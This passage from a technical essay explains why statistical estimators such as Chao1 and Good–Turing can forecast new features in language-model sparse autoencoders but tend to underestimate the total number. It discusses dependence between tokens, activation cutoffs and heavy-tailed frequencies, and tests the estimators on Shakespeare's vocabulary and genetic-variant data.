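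The Cauchy–Schwarz proof of Chao1 works here with binomial probabilities in place of Poisson ones. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) also gives a more intuitive derivation from Good–Turing. The unseen species have a total probability of about $f_1/n$. Species seen once have an average probability of about $2f_2/\big((n-1)f_1\big)$, and the unseen species should be no more common than that on average. Dividing the total by this average therefore gives a lower bound on the number of unseen species, which is Chao2's estimate. As with Chao1, the estimate is nearly unbiased when the rare species are about equally rare.

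The artificial population with probabilities $1/j$ does not meet this condition. After 1,000 draws its expected counts are about $f_1 = 4{,}040$ and $f_2 = 495$, and about 5,000 of the 100,000 features have appeared. Chao2 gives a lower bound of 16,400 unseen features. The true number is about 95,000, nearly six times as many, even though the same singletons predict the next draw almost perfectly.

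### Features on the same token

Features on the same token are not independent. For example, a token in a Python program is likely to activate several features related to code. This dependence does not bias $f_1/n$ or the Good–Toulmin forecast, because both derivations add up expected values over the features, which is valid whether or not the features are independent. It does affect the margin of error.

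Eriksson illustrates the problem with a cave in which all the animals live, so that an expedition finds either every species or none. If nobody has found the cave, every count and the forecast are zero, but the next expedition might find a million species. Requiring the average list to be short would not exclude this case, because a cave with a million species and a one-in-a-million chance of discovery adds only one species to the average list.

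Eriksson instead assumes that no draw contains more than $B$ species, and he makes no assumption about which species occur together. Let $S$ be the number of species in the first sample and $U$ the number of new ones in a further sample $t$ times as large. For $t \le 1$, the mean squared error of Good–Toulmin is at most

$$E[U] + t^2E[S] + t(1+t)(B-1)\,E[S]$$

The last term accounts for the dependence. For a fixed $B$, the bound grows at most linearly with the sample size, as in the classical case. Good–Toulmin's worst case is still within a factor of $1+t$ of the best possible, and the smoothed estimators for $t > 1$ also keep their classical rates.

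A TopK autoencoder meets Eriksson's condition by design. It keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so $B = k$. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) includes dictionaries trained with several values of $k$. The Sonnet dictionaries have no such limit. They average fewer than 300 active latents per token, but the theorem needs a limit that holds on every token.

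The guarantee is rather weak in practice, though. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), which looks for latents associated with recurring writing habits, uses a TopK dictionary with 82,944 latents and $k = 64$. Suppose 70,000 of them have fired in a first sample and we want a forecast for a second sample of the same size. Eriksson's formula allows a typical error of about 3,000 latents, compared with less than 300 if the latents were independent. An error of 3,000 would be large, since only 12,944 latents have not yet fired.

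The actual error is probably much smaller. Most of the extra error comes from pairs of rare species that almost never appear apart. In Eriksson's example, lions can appear only where there are gazelles without harming the estimate, as long as gazelles often appear without lions. A group of rare latents that all fire on the same obscure passage would harm it, because the group would act like a small cave. Also, no one has yet proved that forecast errors are approximately normal for lists, so the method that gave a prediction interval for Corbet's butterflies is not yet as well justified here.

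### Tokens from the same document

Eriksson's result allows any dependence within a draw but requires the draws to be independent of each other. He suggests that independence is more plausible for a collector's days than for individual butterflies, because butterflies of the same species tend to gather in the same places. Features cluster in documents in a similar way. A text about earthquakes will activate earthquake features repeatedly, while most other texts will not activate them at all.

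Several studies of autoencoders give reasons to expect this. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that a latent fires when one of its associated n-grams (short sequences of tokens) is present, so the latent will tend to fire again when a document repeats a phrase. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that after a feature fires, the signal along its direction fades more slowly in natural documents than in a shuffled control that keeps individual sentences intact but removes the continuity between them. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that the usual training objective assumes that latents are independent over time, which conflicts with the structure of real activations.

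Some latents' firing probabilities also depend on position. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that respond to the beginnings of sentences or paragraphs, or track the position in the context. Position dependence is less of a problem for counting than recurrence, which turns what would have been one firing into several. The latents in that study fire often, so they do not affect $f_1$ or $f_2$, and even for a rare latent, the number of times it fires depends mainly on the sum of its firing probabilities over all the tokens.

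Here is an invented test of 40 live latents on ten documents of 100 tokens each.

| Number of latents | Tokens on which each fires | Documents in which each fires |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 or more | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 or more | 2 |
| 14 | 3 or more | 3 or more |

The estimates depend heavily on whether we take the token or the document as the sampling unit:

| | Counted by token | Counted by document |
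|---|---|---|
| Sampling units, $n$ | 1,000 | 10 |
| $f_1$ | 6 | 20 |
| $f_2$ | 8 | 6 |
| Unseen latents (Chao2) | 2.2 | 30 |
| Total latents (Chao2) | 42 | 70 |
| 95% confidence interval | 40 to 53 | 50 to 134 |
| New latents expected in the next document | 0.6 | 2 |

The intervals use Chao and Colwell's formula, which assumes independent units. The narrower interval for tokens is misleading because the 1,000 tokens come from only ten documents and are not independent. Leaving out each document in turn is an easy way to check the last row. Twenty latents each fire in only one document, so leaving out a document loses two latents on average, not 0.6.

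A simple calculation shows how much the recurrence matters. Suppose that every feature is equally rare and appears in $\lambda$ of the sampled documents on average. In a document where it appears, it fires exactly once with probability $g_1$ and exactly twice with probability $g_2$. In a large sample, Chao2 applied to documents would give the correct number of unseen features on average. Applied to tokens, it would give only the fraction

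$$\frac{\lambda g_1^2}{\lambda g_1^2 + 2g_2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $g_1 = g_2 = 0.3$, close to the values in the invented test, the fraction is 8%. It can never exceed 100%, so counting by token still gives a valid lower bound, though it may be nearly useless. Chao and Colwell describe a more general proof, by Puig and Kokonendji, that covers clustered counts of this kind.

However, counting by document makes the margin of error harder to guarantee. With $k = 64$, a document of 1,000 tokens could activate as many as 64,000 different latents, so $B$ is 64,000 and Eriksson's error bound becomes useless for a dictionary of 82,944 latents. Taking a single random token from each document keeps both the independence and the small $B$, but it uses the text less efficiently. A sample of 10 million tokens would require 10 million documents, and the model would still have to process the text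 before each sampled token, which takes a lot of computation.

Even documents can depend on one another, for example when a collection is sorted by source or contains copies of the same page. Eriksson found a related problem in messages from a social network. His estimators made excellent forecasts when he shuffled the messages but not when he kept them in their original order. He suggests testing for independence by using the early part of the data to forecast how many new items will appear in the later part. This test would be easy to run on text, since it only requires forecasting the number of new latents in the second half of the documents from the first half, then counting them.

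### The activation cutoff

All these counts depend on when a latent counts as firing. A latent in a ReLU autoencoder is either zero or positive, and the simplest rule counts every positive value as a firing. A stricter cutoff ignores weak firings, which may be noise or faint instances of the feature. Raising the cutoff can decrease $f_1$ by removing a latent's only firing, or increase it by removing one of a latent's two firings.

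Changing the cutoff can greatly raise or lower the estimated total. In the invented test, suppose that a stricter cutoff removes 8 of the 20 latents that appear in a single document and changes nothing else. Chao2, counted by document, falls from 70 to 43. If the cutoff instead removes one of the two documents for 3 of the 6 latents that appear in two, Chao2 rises from 70 to 119. Both examples change only the counts of a few rare latents, so it would be sensible to calculate $f_1$, $f_2$ and the estimate at several cutoffs before relying on any of them.

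Setting each latent's cutoff at a fraction of its own maximum, such as 10%, adjusts for differences in scale, but it tends to push Chao2 up if the maximum comes from the same sample. A singleton's only firing is also its maximum, so it always passes the cutoff. The rule can therefore turn latents seen twice into singletons but can't remove any existing singletons.

Low cutoffs may also make recurrence look worse. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* finds that some signal along a feature's direction remains after the tokens that activate it, so a lower cutoff could turn one firing into a run of several. This would change the counts by token but not by document, since a run within one document counts only once.

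In a TopK autoencoder, the cutoff for counting a latent as active changes from token to token. A latent with the same strength may count as active on a simple token and inactive on one where 64 others are stronger. *Priors in Time* warns that a dictionary loses structure when the activations are denser than its sparsity budget allows. The limit on active latents that satisfies Eriksson's condition may therefore hide features that are present, and changing $k$ would change how often the same features count as firing.

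## Why heavy tails break estimates of the total

Even with independent sampling units and no spurious firings, Chao1 could miss most of a model's features if their frequencies had a heavy tail. In a heavy-tailed population, frequency falls so slowly with rank that many members are rare. Most of the unseen members are much rarer than those that appeared once or twice, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ provide very little evidence of them. Words are the best-known heavy-tailed population, and Olah's coffee shop example suggests that features may be another.

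### Zipf's law and Heaps' law

In a long text, the tenth most common word appears roughly a tenth as often as the most common one, and the hundredth roughly a hundredth as often. This is Zipf's law. In its general form, the word of rank $i$ has probability

$$p_i = \frac{C}{i^a}$$

with $a$ near 1 for words. As Boytsov (2017), in *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law*, points out, $a$ can't be exactly 1 in an unlimited vocabulary, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, whereas probabilities must add up to 1. The firing frequencies of features don't have to add up to 1, but their sum is the average number of features active on a token, which must at least be finite. So if features follow Zipf's law, either $a$ is above 1 or the list of features ends somewhere. Chao1 goes wrong in both cases, in different ways.

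Heaps' law concerns the growth of vocabulary. The number of distinct words in a text of $n$ words, $K$, grows roughly as $n^\sigma$, with $\sigma$ below 1. We can derive this from Zipf's law. The word of rank $i$ appears $nC/i^a$ times on average, which is more than once for ranks up to $(nC)^{1/a}$. The text will contain most of the words commoner than that and few of the words that are much rarer, so the vocabulary grows as $n^{1/a}$, and $\sigma = 1/a$. Adding up the exact probabilities for independently drawn words gives the same power of $n$ with a constant in front:

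$$K \approx \Gamma(1-\sigma)\,(nC)^{\sigma}$$

If $a = 2$, for example, a text 100 times as long has 10 times as many distinct words.

The relation $\sigma = 1/a$ is strictly true only for an infinite population. Lü, Zhang and Zhou (2010) found in *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* that in a finite population, the exponent of vocabulary growth depends on the size of the system. Growth also has to stop when nothing new is left to find. Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026), in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, describe three stages. At first nearly every draw is new, then growth follows Heaps' law, and finally it levels off. In most of their data sets, which range from texts to microbes, growth never levels off. The exceptions are financial and genetic data, in which researchers already know nearly all the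 components. We should therefore expect the curve to be still rising in most samples of large finite populations, so a rising curve is poor evidence that a population is infinite.

### Chao1 under an endless power law

Suppose first that $a$ is above 1 and the list of species never ends. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, give a formula that turns the growth curve into frequency counts. If $K(n)$ is the expected number of species in a sample of average size $n$, then

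$$E[f_r] = \frac{n^r}{r!}\left|\frac{d^r K}{dn^r}\right|$$

For $r = 1$ this is the Good–Turing estimate in another form, since the rate at which new species appear, $dK/dn$, equals $f_1/n$. Under Heaps' law, $K$ is proportional to $n^\sigma$, and differentiating once and then twice gives

$$f_1 \to \sigma K, \qquad f_2 \to \frac{\sigma(1-\sigma)}{2}\,K$$

Putting these into Chao1 gives the estimate of the unseen species, and adding the $K$ species already seen gives the total:

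$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} \to \frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\,K, \qquad \hat{S} \to \frac{K}{1-\sigma}$$

The true total is infinite. The Chao1 estimate is a fixed multiple of the number of species seen so far, twice that number when $\sigma = 0.5$ and ten times when $\sigma = 0.9$. This is still a valid lower bound, but it never stops growing as the sample grows.

The results below are for probabilities proportional to $1/i^2$, calculated from the large-sample formulas. The intervals use the same Chao and Colwell formula as the test on ten documents.

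| Draws | Species seen | Total (Chao1) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 138 | 276 | 209 to 407 |
| 1 million | 1,382 | 2,764 | 2,500 to 3,100 |
| 100 million | 13,820 | 27,640 | 26,700 to 28,600 |

At every stage the estimate looks like a finite total, and the interval narrows relative to it. Someone who stopped at a million draws would have a precise-looking estimate of about 2,800 species, and nothing in the interval would suggest that a longer sample would contain five times as many. The interval accounts only for chance variation in $f_1$ and $f_2$, not for the gap between the lower bound and the true total, which here is infinite.

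Repeating the estimate at several sample sizes can show whether it is reliable. If it rises in step with the sample, it is probably far too low. The counts can also test the power law itself. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, show that $f_1/K$ converges to $\sigma$ when the population has a tail of this kind. The two limits above give a second estimate of $\sigma$, $1 - 2f_2/f_1$, which should agree with the first. For Corbet's butterflies, $f_1/K$ is $118/620 = 0.19$ but $1 - 2f_2/f_1$ is $-0.25$. Since $\sigma$ can't be negative, an endless power law does not fit his catch. Under such a law, the number of species caught twice would be less than half the number caught once, but he caught 74 species twice and 118 once.

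### A finite population

The case of $a = 1$ needs a last rank. Suppose there are $N$ features with $p_i = C/i$, and let $\lambda = nC/N$ be the expected number of firings of the rarest one in a sample of $n$ tokens. When $N$ is large, we can replace sums over ranks with integrals. If $u$ is the expected number of firings of a feature, the number of features between $u$ and $u + du$ is $nC\,du/u^2$, and $u$ runs from $\lambda$ upwards. A feature with $u$ expected firings is unseen with probability $e^{-u}$, so the true number of unseen features is

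$$f_0 = nC\int_\lambda^\infty \frac{e^{-u}}{u^2}\,du = nC\left(\frac{e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda} - E_1(\lambda)\right)$$

where $E_1(\lambda) = \int_\lambda^\infty (e^{-u}/u)\,du$ is a standard function called the exponential integral. Multiplying the integrand by $u$ gives $f_1$, and multiplying it by $u^2/2$ gives $f_2$:

$$f_1 = nC\,E_1(\lambda), \qquad f_2 = \frac{nC\,e^{-\lambda}}{2}$$

Chao1's estimate of the unseen features is therefore

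$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = nC\,E_1(\lambda)^2\,e^{\lambda}$$

The author calculated the table's figures from these formulas, assuming a million features. The percentages in the last column depend only on $\lambda$, so they would be the same for a billion features.

| $\lambda$ | Features seen | Truly unseen | Unseen (Chao1) | Share of the unseen found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 851,500 | 148,500 | 130,800 | 88% |
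| 0.1 | 277,500 | 722,500 | 367,300 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 50,300 | 949,700 | 164,700 | 17% |
| 0.001 | 7,300 | 992,700 | 40,100 | 4% |

Chao1 is a good estimator once the sample is long enough for the rarest feature to fire about once, but by then 85% of the features have already fired, so there is less need for an estimate. It does worst when most of the population is still unseen. It estimates a total of 47,000 from the shortest sample in the table and 982,000 from a sample a thousand times longer. Ayed and colleagues' artificial population of 100,000 features is another example, with $\lambda = 0.01$.

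Suppose a perfect instrument could detect all the features in Sonnet, that there are 1.3 billion of them (Olah's figure), and that they follow this law, with the most common firing on every token ($C = 1$). A test on 10 million tokens would then have $\lambda = 0.008$. About 53 million features would fire, and Chao1 would give a total of about 240 million, less than a fifth of the true number. But this population has only 22 features active on an average token, while the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues have nearly 300. To reach 300, it would need a $C$ of about 17 and a flatter distribution among the most common features. That would raise $\lambda$ to about 0.13, and Chao1's estimate would include just over half of the unseen features.

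Someone who knew that features followed this law could estimate the total much more accurately. The ratio $f_1/f_2$ equals $2E_1(\lambda)e^\lambda$, which we can solve for $\lambda$, and then $N = 2f_2e^\lambda/\lambda$. In the row with $\lambda = 0.01$, $f_1$ is about 40,400 and $f_2$ about 4,950, and this method returns exactly a million. But the result depends heavily on the assumed law. If the true exponent is 1.1 instead of 1, and the rarest feature has 0.001 expected firings, the same method gives only 36% of the true total. A difference of 0.1 is small, and the method depends on the exponent for features too rare to have been seen.

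### Different totals, nearly the same sample

Ecologists face the same difficulty when they estimate the size of an animal population. They trap, mark and release animals on several occasions, then count how many they caught once, twice and so on. Some animals are harder to catch than others. Link (2003) showed in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that reasonable models of this variation can predict essentially identical data from populations of very different sizes, so even a very large sample can't show which model is right. A small set of dictionaries trained from different random starts gives data of the same form, where each dictionary is a trapping occasion and each feature is an animal.

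*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004), a sequel by the same author, gives an example with six trapping occasions and two possible populations. In the first, the animals' chances of capture on each occasion are spread evenly between 0.9% and 76%. In the second, every animal has one of three chances, about 16%, 45% or 69%. The expected proportions of animals caught once, twice and so on up to six times are exactly the same in both populations. But if an ecologist has caught 100 different animals, about 22 remain uncaught in the first population and 15 in the second. Every animal in either population has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point, so the ambiguity arises even without animals that are almost impossible to catch.

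With $T$ occasions, an animal with capture probability $p$ is caught exactly $j$ times with probability $\binom{T}{j}p^j(1-p)^{T-j}$. For $j \ge 1$, expanding this gives only the powers $p, p^2, \dots, p^T$, so the expected data depend only on the averages of those powers over the population. If one population's averages are all 14/15 of another's, the expected proportions of captured animals caught once, twice, and so on are the same in both, and the populations differ only in the number never caught. Link constructs a pair of distributions with this property for up to nine occasions.

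That construction uses a strange-looking distribution that nobody would choose to fit, but a further example needs only two ordinary ones. With five occasions, a logit-normal distribution of capture chances (a bell curve after a standard transformation) and a beta distribution, both of which ecologists use, predict these percentages of the captured animals:

| Times caught | Logit-normal | Beta |
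|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

For every 100 animals caught, the logit-normal distribution implies 83 uncaught and the beta distribution 156.

Two replies partly defend estimates of the total. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, show that the data determine the population size within the families of distributions that ecologists commonly use. Link agrees that this is possible within one family, but ecologists rarely have grounds for choosing one family over another. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, prove that the total is identifiable without assuming a family if one uses the full likelihood, which includes the probability of the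 number of animals caught. However, their estimates converge to the largest lower bound that the data can support, so they don't remove the gap between that bound and the true total.

A test on tokens has millions of occasions instead of five or six. Mao and Lindsay (2007) show in *Estimating the number of classes* that in the Poisson model, which describes the limit of many occasions, no two frequency distributions give exactly the same expected proportions of species seen once, twice, three times and so on. But two populations with arbitrarily different totals can give almost the same proportions. If $R$ species that each appear $1/R$ times on average are added to any population, the sample gains about one singleton on average, whether $R$ is a thousand or a trillion.

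Mao and Lindsay prove that a rule for calculating an upper confidence limit on the number of species must therefore often return infinity if the limit is to hold in at least 95% of samples from every population. Their bound implies that the limit must be infinite at least 60% of the time if the average sample contains half of the species, and at least 90% of the time if it contains a tenth. A rule that always returned a finite limit would, for some populations, almost always be wrong. Their theorem makes precise Good's opinion, which they quote, that one can usually estimate only "an appropriate lower bound" to the number of species.

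Mao and Lindsay derive a sequence of increasingly tight lower bounds, of which Chao1 is the first. The second uses $f_1$ to $f_4$, the third uses $f_1$ to $f_6$, and so on, and the sequence converges to the true total. For the butterflies, the second bound is 131 unseen species, compared with 94 from Chao1. Mao and Lindsay apply the method to a genetic sample of 2,586 fragments from 1,825 different genes, 1,434 of which appeared once. The successive estimates of the total are about 5,900, 7,000, 7,300, 7,400 and 8,000 genes.

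Higher bounds depend on larger and noisier combinations of the counts, so their random error grows. A conservative 95% lower limit for the same sample is only about 4,400 genes. The gain is also modest under a heavy tail. In the finite population with $\lambda = 0.01$, the second bound would account for 27% of the unseen features, compared with 17% for Chao1, even with no random error.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

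A forecast of how many new species a further sample will contain ignores species too rare to appear in it, so it avoids part of this problem. The limit of about $\log n$ times the original sample that Orlitsky and colleagues proved shows how much. They measure the error of a forecast as a fraction of $nt$, the number of new species there would be if every further draw were new. Always guessing half of $nt$ gives a mean squared error of at most 1/4, without any need for data. For their preferred estimator, the guarantee is

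$$n^{-\log_3(1+2/t)}$$

up to a constant factor. If that factor is 1, a sample of 10 million draws has a better guarantee than the blind guess up to about $t = 20$. A sample of 10 billion raises this to about $t = 29$. If the missing features are a hundred times rarer than the ones we have seen, as in the coffee-shop argument, we would need $t$ of around 100 before most of them appeared.

These guarantees have to cover every population. A forecast can reach much further if we are willing to assume a power-law tail. Eriksson recommends taking $\sigma = f_1/K$ and predicting

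$$\hat{U}(t) = K\left((1+t)^{\sigma} - 1\right)$$

new species, which is Heaps' law extended from the present sample. He proves that under this assumption the range of reliable forecasts grows roughly as the exponential of $n^{\sigma/2}$, far faster than $\log n$, and that the method also works for lists of limited length, such as the active latents of a TopK autoencoder.

A million draws from the population with probabilities proportional to $1/i^2$ contained 1,382 species. From that sample, the formula correctly forecasts about 13,800 species in 100 million draws. The Chao1 estimate of the total from the same sample was 2,764.

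On the finite population of a million features, the formula gradually goes wrong. After the shortest sample, with $\lambda = 0.001$, 7,300 features have fired and $f_1/K$ is 0.86. The other estimate of $\sigma$, $1 - 2f_2/f_1$, is 0.84, so the sample looks reasonably like an endless power law. These are the forecasts for longer samples:

| Total sample, as a multiple of the first | Features forecast | Features actually seen |
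|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53,600 | 50,300 |
| 100 | 391,000 | 277,500 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 million | 851,500 |

The first forecast is only 6% too high, but the last is nearly three times the size of the whole population. Eriksson's formula can forecast that far ahead only because it assumes a constant growth exponent, but here the exponent falls from 0.86 to 0.80, 0.66 and 0.26 as the sample grows. Lü and colleagues also found that the exponent is not constant in finite systems. From the same short sample, Chao1 estimates a total of 47,000, while Eriksson's formula forecasts millions and has no upper limit as $t$ grows. The true total lies between the two.

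### What a floor on frequency would add

Theorists estimating the total number of species usually assume that no species is rarer than some known frequency, $1/k$. If each draw yields one species, there can then be at most $k$ species. In *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*, Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020) call the problem ill-posed without such a minimum frequency, and use one to calculate how large Chao1's error can be. Little was known about the size of that error before their paper.

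They compare it with the simplest estimator, which is the number of species seen. For that, the typical error in the worst case is about $k e^{-n/k}$. For Chao1 with $f_2 + 1$ in the denominator, the main part of the bound is smaller by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{n}{0.557\,k}\right)^2$$

The remaining part becomes negligible in very large samples. The worst-case errors, as percentages of $k$, are then:

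| Draws, as a multiple of $k$ | Counting the species seen | Chao1 (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 96% |

The pattern is the same as in the finite population because the rarest feature there has frequency $C/N$, which makes $n/k$ equal to $\lambda$. Chao1 improves greatly on a plain count once there are at least about $k$ draws, but hardly at all when there are far fewer.

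Better estimators exist when $k$ is known. The best possible one needs fewer than $k$ draws, by a factor that grows with $\log k$, and a method based on Chebyshev polynomials achieves this up to constants. In simulations with $k = 10{,}000$, Rajaraman and colleagues found that the polynomial method did better than Chao1 on Zipf's law, a geometric distribution and a mixture of two frequencies. Chao1 did better only when all the species were equally common. But the polynomial method takes $k$ as an input, and choosing $k$ requires knowing the rarest feature's frequency, which nobody knows.

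### Why the missing mass is easier

Heavy tails don't cause this problem for Good–Turing. In the finite population with $\lambda = 0.001$, where Chao1 accounts for 4% of the unseen features, the Good–Turing estimate $f_1/n$ is correct on average, and its typical random error is a little over 1% of the missing mass. Both estimators use the same singletons, but Good–Turing estimates the missing mass rather than the number of unseen features.

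An unseen feature adds $p_i$ to the missing mass but adds 1 to the number of unseen features, however rare it is. Suppose $p_i = C/i$, and we group the rare features into those expected to fire between 0.1 and 0.01 times, between 0.01 and 0.001 times, and so on. Each group has ten times as many features as the one before but the same combined frequency. Adding one more group of even rarer features therefore increases the number of features tenfold but the missing mass by only a fixed amount.

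We can see this by extending the artificial population of 100,000 features to a million, with the same law and the same 1,000 draws:

| | 100,000 features | 1 million features |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 4,038 | 6,332 |
| $f_2$ | 495 | 500 |
| New features expected on the next draw | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Unseen features (Chao1) | 16,500 | 40,100 |
| Unseen features (true) | 95,000 | 992,700 |

The 900,000 extra features add about 2,300 singletons and only 5 features seen twice. These counts are enough for Good–Turing, because the extra singletons appear at the same rate as the extra features will on later draws. Chao1 would need far more data to determine whether the extra singletons came from thousands of features or hundreds of thousands.

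Heavy tails help Good–Turing estimate the missing mass. Ohannessian and Dahleh explain why in *Distribution-Dependent Performance of the Good-Turing Estimator for the Missing Mass*, using the combined probability $F(x)$ of all species with $p_i \le x$. If $F(x)$ shrinks roughly as $x^\rho$ when $x$ approaches zero, they call $\rho$ the accrual rate and prove that the expected missing mass shrinks roughly as $n^{-\rho}$. A geometric distribution, in which each species is rarer than the last by a constant factor, has an accrual rate of 1. A power law has an accrual rate of $1-\sigma$, which is 1/2 for probabilities proportional to $1/i^2$.

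Good–Turing's average error is of order $1/n$ for any population. If $\rho$ is above 1, the missing mass soon falls below $1/n$, so always answering zero could match that average error. If $\rho$ is below 1, the missing mass eventually becomes much larger than the error, so the estimate is informative. Ohannessian and Dahleh suggest that this is why the estimator has worked so well for language and been less popular elsewhere.

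A 2012 proof shows that the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass converges to 1 under a heavy tail, but not under a geometric distribution. Ayed and colleagues later proved the same for features that fire together. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that the relative error shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-\sigma/2}$, as expected for the random error in a count that grows as $n^\sigma$. With probabilities proportional to $1/i^2$, a million draws give 691 singletons with a random error of 4%, and 100 million give 6,910 with an error of 1%.

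The missing mass can even provide an upper limit on the number of unseen features, if we have a floor on their frequency. When every unseen feature fires on at least a share $p_{\min}$ of tokens, their number is at most the missing mass divided by $p_{\min}$:

$$f_0 \le \frac{M_n}{p_{\min}} \approx \frac{f_1}{n\,p_{\min}}$$

In the earlier example of 10 million tokens with 100,000 singletons, the missing mass is about 0.01 features per token. If no feature fires less often than once in a billion tokens, at most about 10 million features remain unseen. If the minimum is once in 100 billion tokens, up to about a billion could remain unseen. The sample gives no reason to prefer either minimum, because a feature firing at either rate would almost certainly not have fired in 10 million tokens.

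## Tests on data where the answer is known

In theory, forecasts should be accurate for a further sample up to a few times as large as the first, while estimates of the total will often be far too low. Anyone can test a forecast by hiding part of a data set and predicting what it contains, or by waiting for more data. Testing an estimate of the total requires a complete list of species, which rarely exists outside a simulation.

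### Shakespeare's vocabulary

*Estimating the Number of Unseen Species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) is about how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct. He used 14,376 of them exactly once and 4,343 exactly twice. Good–Toulmin predicts that a second body of work of the same length would contain 11,430 new words. Eriksson's variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 11,000 to 11,800, which is probably too narrow because it treats neighbouring words as independent. Nobody can check the prediction, because no second body of work exists.

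Efron and Thisted also concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that he never used. They used linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value that satisfies a set of constraints. Chao1 gives a weaker lower bound from the same counts, $14{,}376^2/(2 \times 4{,}343) \approx 23{,}800$. Mao and Lindsay's second bound also uses the 2,292 words that appear three times and the 1,463 that appear four times, and gives about 38,600.

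Shakespeare's word counts look fairly close to an endless power law. The two estimates of the tail index, $f_1/K$ and $1 - 2f_2/f_1$, are 0.46 and 0.40, whereas for Corbet's butterflies they were 0.19 and −0.25. Chao1's estimate of 23,800 is probably much too low, because with a tail like this it would keep rising if more of Shakespeare's writing turned up. But there is no list of the words he knew to check it against.

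A small test became possible in 1985, when the scholar Gary Taylor attributed a newly found poem of 429 words to Shakespeare. In *Did Shakespeare Write a Newly-Discovered Poem?* (1987), Thisted and Efron compared its vocabulary with predictions from the known works. The poem is so short that only the first term of Good–Toulmin matters, and the expected number of new words is

$$429 \times \frac{14{,}376}{884{,}647} \approx 7.0$$

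The poem contained nine. A random count that averages seven will be nine or more about 27% of the time, so the prediction was reasonably good.

However, any number from 3 to 12 would have been unsurprising, so this was an easy test to pass. Thisted and Efron were also using the formula to judge whether Shakespeare wrote the poem, which many scholars doubt. A bad prediction would have been evidence against his authorship at least as much as against the formula. Like any estimate of the missing mass, the prediction also provides no information about the total.

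Orlitsky and colleagues ran a more demanding test on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. They drew a random sample of the words, used the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator to predict how many new words the rest of the play contained, and averaged the results over 100 trials. A 20% sample, which corresponds to $t = 4$, was enough for an accurate estimate. The results were similar when they used the opening of the play instead of a random sample. This is encouraging for features, because words cluster in passages as features do. The estimator also did well on bacteria from human skin and on American surnames, and in all these tests it was more accurate than ACE and the other estimators they tried.

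These tests check a total in one sense, since the play's whole vocabulary is known. But even the rarest word makes up 1 in 31,999 of the text, so it had a 20% chance of appearing in the sample. The coffee-shop argument, however, concerns features a hundred times rarer than those already found.

### Genetic variants

Genetic variants are a closer match to features. A variant is a difference between a person's genome and a reference genome, and every person carries thousands of them, much as a token activates many features. *Exome sequencing and analysis of 454,787 UK Biobank participants* reports a median per person of 10,273 synonymous variants, which leave a protein unchanged, and 9,292 missense variants, which change one of its building blocks. Variants at nearby positions also tend to occur together, though the usual forecasting methods treat them as independent.

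Ionita-Laza, Lange and Laird (2009), in *Estimating the number of unseen variants in the human genome*, treated the search for new variants as a species problem. They assumed that variant frequencies follow a beta distribution and predicted how many variants above a chosen minimum frequency would appear in a new group of people. They found that about 150 people are enough to identify 80% of the variants with a frequency of at least 0.1%, but that finding all of them takes more than 3,000. Most of that 80% must be more common than 0.1%, because a variant at exactly that frequency has only a 26% chance of appearing among 150 people, who have 300 copies of each gene. Finding all the variants above the minimum frequency is a realistic target because the minimum excludes the rarest ones.

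In *Quantifying unobserved protein-coding variants in human populations provides a roadmap*, Zou, Valiant and colleagues (2016) tested a method that doesn't assume a fixed formula for the frequencies. It uses linear programming to find the frequency distribution whose expected counts best match the observed $f_1, f_2, \dots$, then calculates what a larger sample would contain. They fitted the method to a random tenth of a dataset covering the protein-coding DNA of 60,706 people and predicted the number of distinct variants in the whole dataset, a forecast at $t = 9$. They report accurate predictions for every type of variant and every population.

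On the same test, a jackknife that uses $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ consistently underestimated the number of variants. Its confidence intervals were still very narrow, because these three counts vary little when the sample is large. Chao1's intervals had the same problem in the heavy-tailed populations of the previous section.

Zou and colleagues then used data from 33,778 people to forecast how many variants a sequencing project would find in 500,000 people, a sample about 15 times as large. The UK Biobank study later sequenced nearly that many people, so the two sets of figures are worth comparing, though neither paper does so.

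| Type of variant | Forecast for 500,000 people | Found in 454,787 people |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymous | 3.4 million | 3.46 million |
| Missense | 7.5 million | 7.88 million |
| Loss of function | 400,000 | 915,000 |

The study found 2% more synonymous variants and 5% more missense variants than forecast, in 9% fewer people. This is good for such a long-range forecast, although some errors may have cancelled out. The forecast was for a group with the ancestry of the US population, whereas the later data came from Britain, and the two projects may not have covered exactly the same stretches of DNA.

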